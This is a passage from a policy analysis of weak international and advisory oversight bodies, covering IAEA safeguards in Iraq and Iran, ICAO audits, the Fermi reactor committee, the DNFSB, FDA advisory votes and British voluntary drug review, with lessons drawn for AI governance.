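INPO's inspectors can enter a plant because its owner has agreed. International inspectors need the agreement of a government, which has its own police and army and is much harder to pressure. Two international agencies have worked under this constraint for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material and advises on reactor safety, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Neither can punish a government. ICAO's findings have had more effect than the IAEA's, mainly where authorities in a large market have used similar findings to keep airlines out.

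### From a declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA has two jobs that people often confuse. Its safeguards check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, as VCDNP's *Diversion and non compliance* (2022) explains. Inspectors therefore have a legal right to count the uranium in a plant. The IAEA also reviews reactor safety, but these reviews are mostly voluntary, so its experts usually need an invitation to assess, for example, whether a plant's sea wall is high enough.

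Safeguards begin when a government declares its nuclear facilities, their designs and the material in them. Operators then keep accounts of this material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 520 kg, the operator has to explain the 30 kg difference.

Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They need the seals and cameras because measurement alone is too imprecise at a large plant. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kg.

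Accounting also relies on uranium being missing from a store after someone takes it, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews proposals to adapt nuclear controls to AI, along with calls for an AI agency like the IAEA. Proposals to adapt the controls tend to focus on advanced chips, which inspectors could at least count.

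Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find a breach "shall report" it to the director general, who must report it to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that the country has broken its obligations, it must tell all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. The Board can also suspend the agency's assistance to a country that fails to correct the breach, as Fisher (2023) notes, but this matters little to a government determined to build a bomb. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. It needs nine of its 15 votes to do so, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision.

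Most of this work is routine. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and reached conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). By 2022 there had been only six cases of non-compliance. Safeguards may have deterred some governments from cheating, but most probably did not want a bomb anyway, and inspectors may have missed some that did.

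### Iraq's undeclared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the material in order. They missed Iraq's secret work on ways to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors' accounts were accurate but covered only what Iraq had chosen to declare. AI evaluators would be in a similar position if a developer let them test one model and did not mention a more capable one it was using internally.

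After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 they photographed a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from them, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme the following month, and the Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with undeclared work elsewhere. A country that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of uranium long after the rest is gone. But each country decides whether to adopt the protocol. The inspectors' success in Iraq in 1991 is also weak evidence of what a body that relies on consent can do, because the Iraqi government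 had just lost a war and could not easily refuse.

### Iran and the loss of access

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. By then the IAEA had spent several years asking about uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

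The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks. Its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA's yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the stockpile remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it has been unable to check.

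Between June 2025 and February 2026, Iran gave inspectors access at least once to every declared site that the attacks had not affected, except an unfinished power plant, according to AM 590 The Answer's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its work in the country. Its inspectors later returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In mid-November they still had no access to any other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and the agency could not rule out that declared material had been diverted.

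From outside, the agency can do little more than study satellite images. Early in 2026, the images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Iran has declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but has not told the agency exactly where it is.

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and that such safeguards would be inconsistent with its essential security. This argument has some force, because a government under attack has reason to fear that its enemies will learn where its uranium is, and inspectors cannot easily work in a bombed tunnel. But danger alone does not explain which sites Iran opened. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr even though the fighting had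 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, while it kept them out of laboratories that the June 2025 attacks had not touched. Iran had a practical reason to cooperate at Bushehr, where it was preparing to move spent fuel into a new store and arranging for the IAEA to bring in the equipment to verify the move.

Grossi has tried to negotiate the inspectors' return. In September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2026 an interim deal between Iran and the United States provided for IAEA supervision, and Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen", according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*. Five months later, inspectors had not reached the enrichment sites.

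The Board meanwhile put off telling the Security Council about its own finding. The Statute requires it to do so but sets no deadline. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Board that it had postponed this "mandatory action" for more than a year to give Iran further chances to comply. The Board voted for the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed.

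The Board had last referred Iran to the Council in 2006. That time, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran kept enriching uranium for years, but the sanctions, together with tougher American and European sanctions on its oil and banks, helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal.

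In 2026 the Council was too divided to repeat this. Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. Both argue that those sanctions ended in October 2025, while Britain says they still bind every country. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. Russia and China could not stop the Council from hearing Grossi on 27 October, because no country can veto a vote on the agenda, but they can veto any new penalty.

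The IAEA's finding was at least as serious in 2026 as it had been 20 years earlier, but its influence fell because the Security Council's permanent members no longer agreed on what to do about Iran. In the model of why companies follow advice, S, the loss a company expects from action by others, can likewise collapse for reasons unrelated to the quality of the inspectors' work.

An outside sanction can also be far harsher than the inspectors wanted. The Board's finding came a day before Israel bombed Iran. It probably did not cause the attack, which Israel had been planning for months, but the timing made it easier for Iran to portray the agency as an accomplice. An oversight body that leaves punishment to others cannot ensure that it is proportionate, and may lose its access because of what they do.

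### Safety reviews and Japan's nuclear regulator

The IAEA has even less power over reactor safety, where it relies on governments to review one another. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, accept broad duties, such as separating the nuclear regulator from organisations that promote nuclear power. Every three years each government writes a report on how it is meeting these duties. The other members read it, send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna, mostly in private. The convention has no penalties. Reviewers also rely mainly on the government's own report, so they are less likely to find weaknesses that the government has overlooked or would rather not mention.

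Governments can also invite the IAEA to send a team of experts. In June 2007 a team reviewed Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer. It also recommended clarifying how NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, divided their work.

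NISA was still part of the ministry when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Japan replaced it with an independent regulator in September 2012. The reviewers had noticed the right problem four years before the disaster, but they described it so mildly that the government could reasonably have read the report as praise. They were guests of the agency under review, which may have affected their tone.

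It is harder to say whether firmer advice would have prevented the meltdowns. Tepco did not tell NISA about its 2008 tsunami calculation until four days before the tsunami struck. A more independent regulator might have demanded the figure earlier and ordered better defences. But in 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims for damages against the government, partly because it thought a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the actual one, which was much larger and came from a different direction. The ruling does not settle the question, because a regulator could have ordered other precautions, such as watertight rooms for the emergency generators.

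Even after the disaster, governments did not agree to give the convention more force. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to design new reactors, and upgrade old ones, to prevent large releases of radiation. In 2015 the members adopted these aims only as a non-binding declaration.

### Airline audits and closed markets

ICAO faces a similar problem in aviation. It writes standards for its 193 member states, and since 1999 it has audited all of them on how well they supervise their own airlines, airports and air traffic control. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, such as whether the country has enough qualified inspectors and whether those inspectors follow up the faults they find. Each country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

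A country could have an average score of 80% and still have nobody competent to check its largest airline. ICAO therefore also issues a "significant safety concern" when a government creates an immediate risk by letting an operator fly without meeting minimum requirements.

Governments originally saw one another's full results only in confidence. In 2006 they agreed to let the public see them, and ICAO gave each country until March 2008 to consent to publication, after which it would name those that had not. Naming them was a clever use of a weak power, because it made their refusal public.

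ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its members can keep foreign airlines out of their own airspace. Since 1992 the FAA has rated other governments on whether they meet ICAO's standards. It places those that don't in Category 2. Airlines from Category 2 countries can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on these carriers under their own flight numbers.

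A downgrade can be expensive. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, so Mexican airlines could not add American routes as travel recovered from the pandemic, while their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its top rating in September 2023. India lost its top rating in January 2014, recruited more inspectors and regained it in April 2015. Both governments had to spend money on lawyers and inspectors, but this cost (C in the model) was much smaller than the cost of staying shut out of a growing market (K).

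The European Union goes further and bans airlines altogether. In January 2004 a Flash Airlines jet crashed off Egypt, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline over safety problems, but the French passengers had no easy way of knowing this. The EU published its first common list of banned airlines in 2006. It draws on ICAO's audits and on inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports to decide which airlines to list, and it can ban every airline from a country whose government supervises them badly.

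These authorities decide for themselves how to respond to ICAO's findings. In June 2015 ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand. That December the FAA downgraded the country, but the EU decided not to ban its airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, while the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025. An ICAO finding still gives these regulators evidence and makes inaction harder to defend.

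Bans also don't always work quickly. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in July 2007 after a series of accidents. Garuda, the national carrier, wanted to fly to Amsterdam, and the EU lifted its ban within two years. The government took much longer to improve its oversight. Indonesia's ICAO score was still only about 45% in 2014. It reached about 80% by 2017, and the EU lifted its last restrictions in 2018. Airlines with no plans to fly to Europe had less reason to care about the ban, and Indonesia has a very large domestic market.

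These cases are good evidence that losing access to a market can make governments improve their oversight. They do not show how many crashes this prevented, especially since bans often follow an unusually bad run of accidents, and accidents might have fallen anyway. A better test would compare countries that have similar ICAO scores but differ in whether their airlines fly to the United States or Europe. If threats to market access work, scores should rise faster in the countries whose airlines fly there. Serious accidents should also fall faster in those countries, though they may be too rare for a difference to be detectable.

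Aviation sanctions are easier to use than UN sanctions because the FAA can restrict Mexican airlines without China's agreement, whereas China can veto sanctions at the UN. They work best against a country that wants access to the market excluding it. Iran's leaders may regard their nuclear programme as essential to their survival, so sanctions would need to be far harsher to change their minds. A frontier AI developer would probably respond more like an airline, since it needs customers. But most leading developers are American and would keep their home market if a foreign government banned them.

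## Expert committees whose advice a government may reject

The IAEA has to persuade dozens of governments before a country that breaks its obligations faces any consequences. Some advisory bodies need to persuade only one official or agency with the power to act. Three such American bodies have advised the government for decades on civilian reactors, nuclear weapons plants and medicines.

### The Fermi reactor

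In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC began receiving safety advice in 1953 from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members were part-time outside experts. The committee's best-known disagreement with the AEC concerned a plan to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) traces the dispute through the AEC's records.

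The Fermi plant was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes new fuel as it runs, cooled by liquid sodium. The only American experience with generating power this way came from a small experimental reactor in Idaho, part of whose core melted during a test in November 1955. Experiments there had also shown that under some conditions the nuclear reaction sped up as the core got hotter, whereas in a safe design it should slow down.

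On 6 June 1956 the committee told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor would not endanger the public. The committee did not say that the design was unsafe, but it wanted experiments to show that the chain reaction would slow if the core overheated and that the containment building would hold if the fuel melted. It doubted that the results would arrive before the company wanted to start the reactor.

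All the members agreed to the letter, but it did not show how widely their opinions varied. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on the reactor, estimated that he was about 95% confident in the proposed experiments and that some colleagues were as little as 50% confident. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide how much risk the country should accept. The NTSB and the FAA divide their work in much the same way.

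The AEC's staff agreed that much remained unknown but expected research to settle it in time. The company promised to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, which let the company build the reactor but required it to resolve the safety problems before operation. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress in June that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August.

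It is hard to say whether the AEC rejected the advice, so an acceptance rate could reasonably count this case either way. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted no, did so because the committee had not changed its view since June. But the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against them, because it had tied the project to more research.

I think the AEC accepted the advice to do more research because it helped a programme the AEC wanted to succeed, and put off the advice to wait for the results because waiting would have delayed a project its chairman had publicly praised. A conditional permit also makes a later refusal harder. The company had already spent $8 million by June 1956, and the more it spent, the more awkward it would be for the AEC to refuse to let the reactor operate.

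### How the committee's reports became public

The AEC tried to keep the June letter private, but Murray revealed its conclusions to a House subcommittee while arguing for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, then asked for the full text. The AEC sent it on the understanding that he would keep it confidential, and his staff sent it back. The governor of Michigan, where the reactor was to be built, also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused. It released the letter in October, after three labour unions petitioned for a hearing on the reactor's safety.

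Anderson responded with a bill to give the committee a permanent legal basis and make its reports public. AEC officials objected that members would write less candidly for publication, which is also INPO's main argument for secrecy. But Anderson attached his proposal to the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents, which the AEC wanted badly enough to support the whole package. The committee provisions became law on 2 September 1957 and are now in the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* section.

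The law required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and to publish its report, except for classified material. Applications to renew a licence now also go to the committee, under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The AEC could still overrule its advisers, but no longer in secret. In the model of why companies follow advice, publication raised d, the chance that a refusal becomes known, almost to 1. An agency that licenses reactors also depends on Congress for its money and powers, so it has good reason to avoid rejecting advice without explanation.

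### The partial meltdown of 1966

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards followed the research for the next six years. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), it told the AEC that new data had removed its earlier reservations. It cited experience with fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union, as well as further work in Idaho. It supported operation at very low power, and in November 1964 it approved operation at up to 200 megawatts of heat.

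On 5 October 1966 fuel in two of the reactor's assemblies partly melted, but nobody was hurt. A loose piece of zirconium had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to those assemblies, according to Touran (2022). The designers had added the zirconium in 1959. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* explains that it lined metal guides beneath the core and was supposed to help spread out the molten fuel so that it could cool if the core ever melted. Two pieces broke away from their screws, probably because of the pressure of the flowing sodium.

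The accident does not prove that the committee was right in 1956. It was unsure then how the core would behave as it heated up and whether the building would contain a meltdown. It did not predict that a loose piece of metal would block the coolant, and it had approved the reactor before this happened.

Brooks had made a more general point that still seems right. He wrote in 1956 that a technology this new was likely to produce serious surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that building a prototype first was the best way to find them. The AEC did not insist on a prototype of this design. We can't know whether a prototype would have exposed the fault, since it might not have had the same liners. But an expert committee may be more useful when it warns that a technology needs more testing than when it tries to list everything that could go wrong.

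The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) supported restarting the reactor after the company fitted guards to keep debris from blocking the coolant again. The recommendation was easy to make once everyone knew the cause.

### Advising the owner of the weapons plants

The Department of Energy owns the plants that build and maintain American nuclear weapons and also regulates the plants' safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to provide an outside opinion. The board has almost 100 staff and five members, whom the president appoints for staggered five-year terms (DNFSB, *A General Description*).

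The Board sends formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. Once a recommendation appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, according to the DNFSB. After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying it out. The Board must by law also consider whether its advice is technically and economically feasible, so the Secretary has less reason than the FAA to complain that the advisers ignored the cost.

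By 2009 the Board had issued 50 sets of recommendations, with 227 specific recommendations in total, according to DNFSB's *Recommendations*. That is about two and a half sets a year. The Board also publishes letters, technical reports and weekly notes from its representatives at the plants, which may prompt repairs that don't appear in a count of formal recommendations.

As with replies to the NTSB, accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it. In September 2014 the Board recommended that the Department prepare better for emergencies, partly because of how the Department had responded to a truck fire and a release of radioactive material earlier that year. The Department agreed within about two months but told the Board that it would need longer than the required year to make all the improvements, according to Jacobson and Fletcher (2014), in *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation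 on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*.

In 2019 the Board recommended better protection against fires, explosions and other accidents at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Department rejected the recommendation that September (Leone, 2019, *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*).

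The reason for the refusal worried the Board because its legal task is to protect "public health and safety", and most of the people an accident would harm were the Department's own employees and contractors. If they did not count as the public, the Board could say little about many of the most likely accidents. In June 2020 the Department sent Congress a report on tritium safety that again avoided a legal fight over this question (Leone, 2020, *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*). After a year, the Board had a refusal on the record and a report to Congress, but not the changes it wanted or a clear answer on whether the workers counted as the public.

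An advisory body may have to press a government even for a formal answer. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reports that, in the same month as the tritium refusal, the Board was pressing the Department to formally accept or reject its advice on Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. Anyone drafting a duty to respond to an AI oversight body should therefore define what counts as a response.

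The Secretary of Energy has to pay for repairs from the Department's own budget, which is a reason to resist the Board's advice. The AEC had no such reason when it reviewed the Fermi plant, because another organisation would pay for any changes. No separate regulator can overrule the Secretary, so the Board's main outside ally is Congress. An AI body that sent its recommendations straight to developers would face the same difficulty, because the developers would have to pay to carry them out.

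### How often the FDA follows a committee's vote

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It can seek outside advice on a medicine from a committee of medical and scientific experts and representatives of patients, consumers and industry. The committee's meetings must normally be open to the public. The company and the FDA's staff present the evidence, and members of the public can often speak. The committee then discusses questions written by the FDA and usually votes on them. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

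The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually follows its advisory committees' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with them, or 88%. The paper also cites earlier studies that found somewhat less agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA went against 22% of votes from 2008 to 2015, and another study found 28% disagreement on new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

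These studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter than its advisers. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was usually more restrictive when the two differed, while Daval and colleagues found that it more often approved a drug the committee had voted against. Most of the difference probably comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues looked only one year ahead, while Daval and colleagues checked after one year and again in November 2022.

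| When they checked | Not approved despite a positive vote | Approved despite a negative vote | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 | 30 of 215 |
| November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 | 25 of 207 |

(The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

A year after the votes, the FDA looks stricter than its committees, partly because it has not finished reviewing some of the drugs they supported. Several years later it looks more lenient, because companies have kept working on the drugs that committees voted against. The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence may have emerged by then, so in many of the 20 late approvals the FDA was not really rejecting its committees' advice.

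The cancer drug pembrolizumab shows how misleading the count can be. A committee voted to defer a decision on a new use of the drug until trial results arrived. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use, roughly as the committee had suggested. The FDA approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the trial results were available, against the committees' advice.

The FDA could have settled many of these cases by asking a committee again. It did so for only six of the 66 drugs that committees had rejected. The committee changed its mind each time, and the FDA then approved all six. For most of the other rejected drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the advisers never got to comment on the new evidence.

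### What the agreement rate conceals

A committee and the FDA can agree without either influencing the other, because they look at the same trials. Suppose each reads the evidence separately and has a 94% chance of reaching the better-supported conclusion. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of cases, which is almost exactly the rate that Daval and colleagues found.

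In the later figures, 71% of the votes on new drugs were positive and the FDA approved 78% of the drugs. At those rates, votes and decisions would agree about 62% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 88% of the time, so the votes helped predict the FDA's decisions, though they may not have influenced them.

Daval and colleagues acknowledge this. Their possible explanations include that the advisers persuade the FDA, that they correctly guess its decision, and that the FDA organises the committee to favour the answer it wants. A better study would record what the FDA's own reviewers recommended before each meeting. If the agency often rejected its reviewers' recommendations after the committee disagreed with them, that would be good evidence that the committee had influence.

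The FDA also chooses which drugs to bring to a committee. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite research which found that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. An agency could follow every vote and still avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

The wording of a question can decide a committee's vote. In April 2026 the FDA asked its cancer committee whether AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant had shown a clinically meaningful benefit when doctors switched patients to it before their tumours had visibly grown. The committee voted 6–3 that it had not. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who attended, told McKenzie (*First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*) that members had fixated on whether patients lived longer, which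 the trial was too small to establish. She would have preferred a broader discussion of the treatment strategy and how to test it. A yes-or-no vote gives the public a clear result to compare with the FDA's decision, but it can leave out the most useful advice.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's most notorious disagreement with a committee was over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail, but later concluded from fuller data that one of them showed a small benefit. In November 2020, ten of the committee's eleven members voted against treating that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

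The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help them. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, also worked on Daval's study, so he was not a neutral observer of the FDA, but the study's figures come from public records.

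The FDA could reasonably argue that the evidence on amyloid was a separate question and that patients with a fatal disease might accept a doubtful drug. But if the whole case for approval rested on amyloid, the evidence on amyloid was what most needed outside advice. A committee on AI that could answer only the questions a government or developer put to it would have the same weakness. It should at least be able to add its own questions and reopen a subject if the grounds for a decision change.

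The vote may have mattered even though the FDA rejected it, because it put expert doubts on the record before insurers decided whether to pay. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Medicare reviewed the evidence itself, so the vote can't fully explain its decision, but an advisory body can still influence insurers after a regulator rejects its advice.

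### Fewer meetings in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held seven of these meetings in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. (Jefferies seems to count more narrowly than Daval and colleagues, so their totals are not comparable.) The FDA went against three of the seven votes, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported.

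Seven votes are only weak evidence that disagreement became more common. If the chance of disagreement had stayed at 16%, there would have been about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements in seven independent votes. The fall in the number of meetings is much clearer evidence that the FDA was relying less on its committees.

No committee met to consider a drug between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. A senior FDA official told reporters that the meetings were slow and costly and that some members did not read the material beforehand, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*. Another official had called them redundant. The high agreement rate gives this complaint some support, because a committee that nearly always agrees with the agency may add little to its decisions. But the meetings also let outsiders see trial results that might otherwise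 stay confidential and hear what the FDA's reviewers think of them. The agency has to convince doctors and patients that its decisions are right, even when it would have made the same decisions without a committee.

The FDA held more meetings that summer, including one on gene and cell therapies in late July, and on 30 September it began a national drive to recruit new members. Officials should sometimes reject advice, as one of the summer's votes illustrates. On 23 July a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, small protein-like molecules, despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The vote was a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If the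 FDA followed the recommendation, its agreement rate would rise, but patients might be worse off.

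## Reviewing medicines before the law required it

A vote by an FDA committee matters because the agency can keep a drug off the market. In the early twentieth century, no official in the United States or Britain had that power over most drugs. Doctors and scientists reviewed medicines anyway, and in the 1960s nearly every manufacturer in Britain submitted its new products to a committee with no legal authority. Both countries eventually required this kind of review by law, the United States after a mass poisoning and Britain while its voluntary scheme was still working well.

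### The American Medical Association's list

In 1905 American companies could sell most medicines without telling doctors what was in them. That year the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to examine products that companies promoted to doctors. One of its first reports covered headache remedies that their makers advertised as newly invented compounds. Chemists found that several were simple mixtures containing acetanilide, a cheap painkiller that could damage the blood.

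The AMA opened a laboratory in 1906. Before the Council would accept a product, the company had to disclose its ingredients, support its medical claims and agree not to advertise it to the public. The Council listed accepted products in a regular volume, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. The AMA's journal eventually stopped accepting advertisements for unlisted products, as did many state medical journals.

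This gave the Council a real sanction against companies that sold through doctors, because they needed those journals to reach their customers. A company that sold a worthless tonic through newspaper advertisements had much less to lose, so the Council was weakest against the sellers who cared least about medical opinion, including some of the most dishonest.

The sanction also cost the AMA money, since every refusal turned away a paying advertiser. The AMA ended the Council's acceptance programme in 1955, and its advertising income rose steeply over the following years. A private body that loses money by being strict may not stay strict, even if it was sincere at the start.

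### The sulfanilamide poisonings

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet but poisonous solvent. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether the mixture was safe, and no law required it to. It began shipping the "elixir" in September.

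In October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the AMA that patients were dying. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association put out warnings through newspapers and radio. The Council had never accepted the elixir, so doctors who prescribed only from its list would not have used it, but many other doctors did.

Under the existing law, which dated from 1906, the FDA could not demand safety tests or seize a drug just because it was deadly. It could act against a misbranded drug, which, according to Nightingale's *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, included one sold under another article's name. Massengill's elixir counted as misbranded because an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to seize it.

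The agency sent almost its entire field force to trace the bottles and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons produced. The rest killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The AMA did about as well as an advisory body could once the drug was on sale, finding the cause quickly and publicising it widely, but people had already taken the drug by then.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety to the FDA before they sold a new drug. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. A basic toxicity test would very probably have shown that the elixir was poisonous, so in this case the new power would probably have prevented the deaths.

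### Thalidomide and the promise to ask first

Britain had not copied the American law when the Distillers company began selling thalidomide there as a sedative in 1958. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. Distillers withdrew it in December 1961. According to Social Audit, Richard Crossman, the opposition's health spokesman, said in 1963 that Parliament and the public had "suddenly" realized that a company could sell a drug without satisfying any independent body.

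An independent body might not have stopped thalidomide, but a reviewer who can insist on more evidence may prevent a disaster that she has not thought of. Wilson, in *Living with Drugs*, a 1966 magazine column, thought it most unlikely that such a body would have stopped the drug, because nobody at the time was thinking about drugs that deform a foetus. That is a fair point about what reviewers knew, but the American experience counts against Wilson's conclusion. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled thalidomide, kept asking for better safety evidence and later worried about nerve damage in patients. She did not foresee the birth defects, but the drug was still waiting for approval when other doctors discovered them.

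A group of government advisers under Lord Cohen recommended a voluntary scheme for Britain. Two of them dissented, arguing that it would not meet the need. In April 1963 the government sided with the majority, according to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament. The government said it was already preparing legislation, but that this would take time and drug safety should not wait.

The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work in January 1964. It was usually known as the Dunlop Committee, after its first chairman, the Edinburgh professor Sir Derrick Dunlop. The industry's trade associations voluntarily promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients or market it without the committee's approval, and the members had no legal duty to keep that promise.

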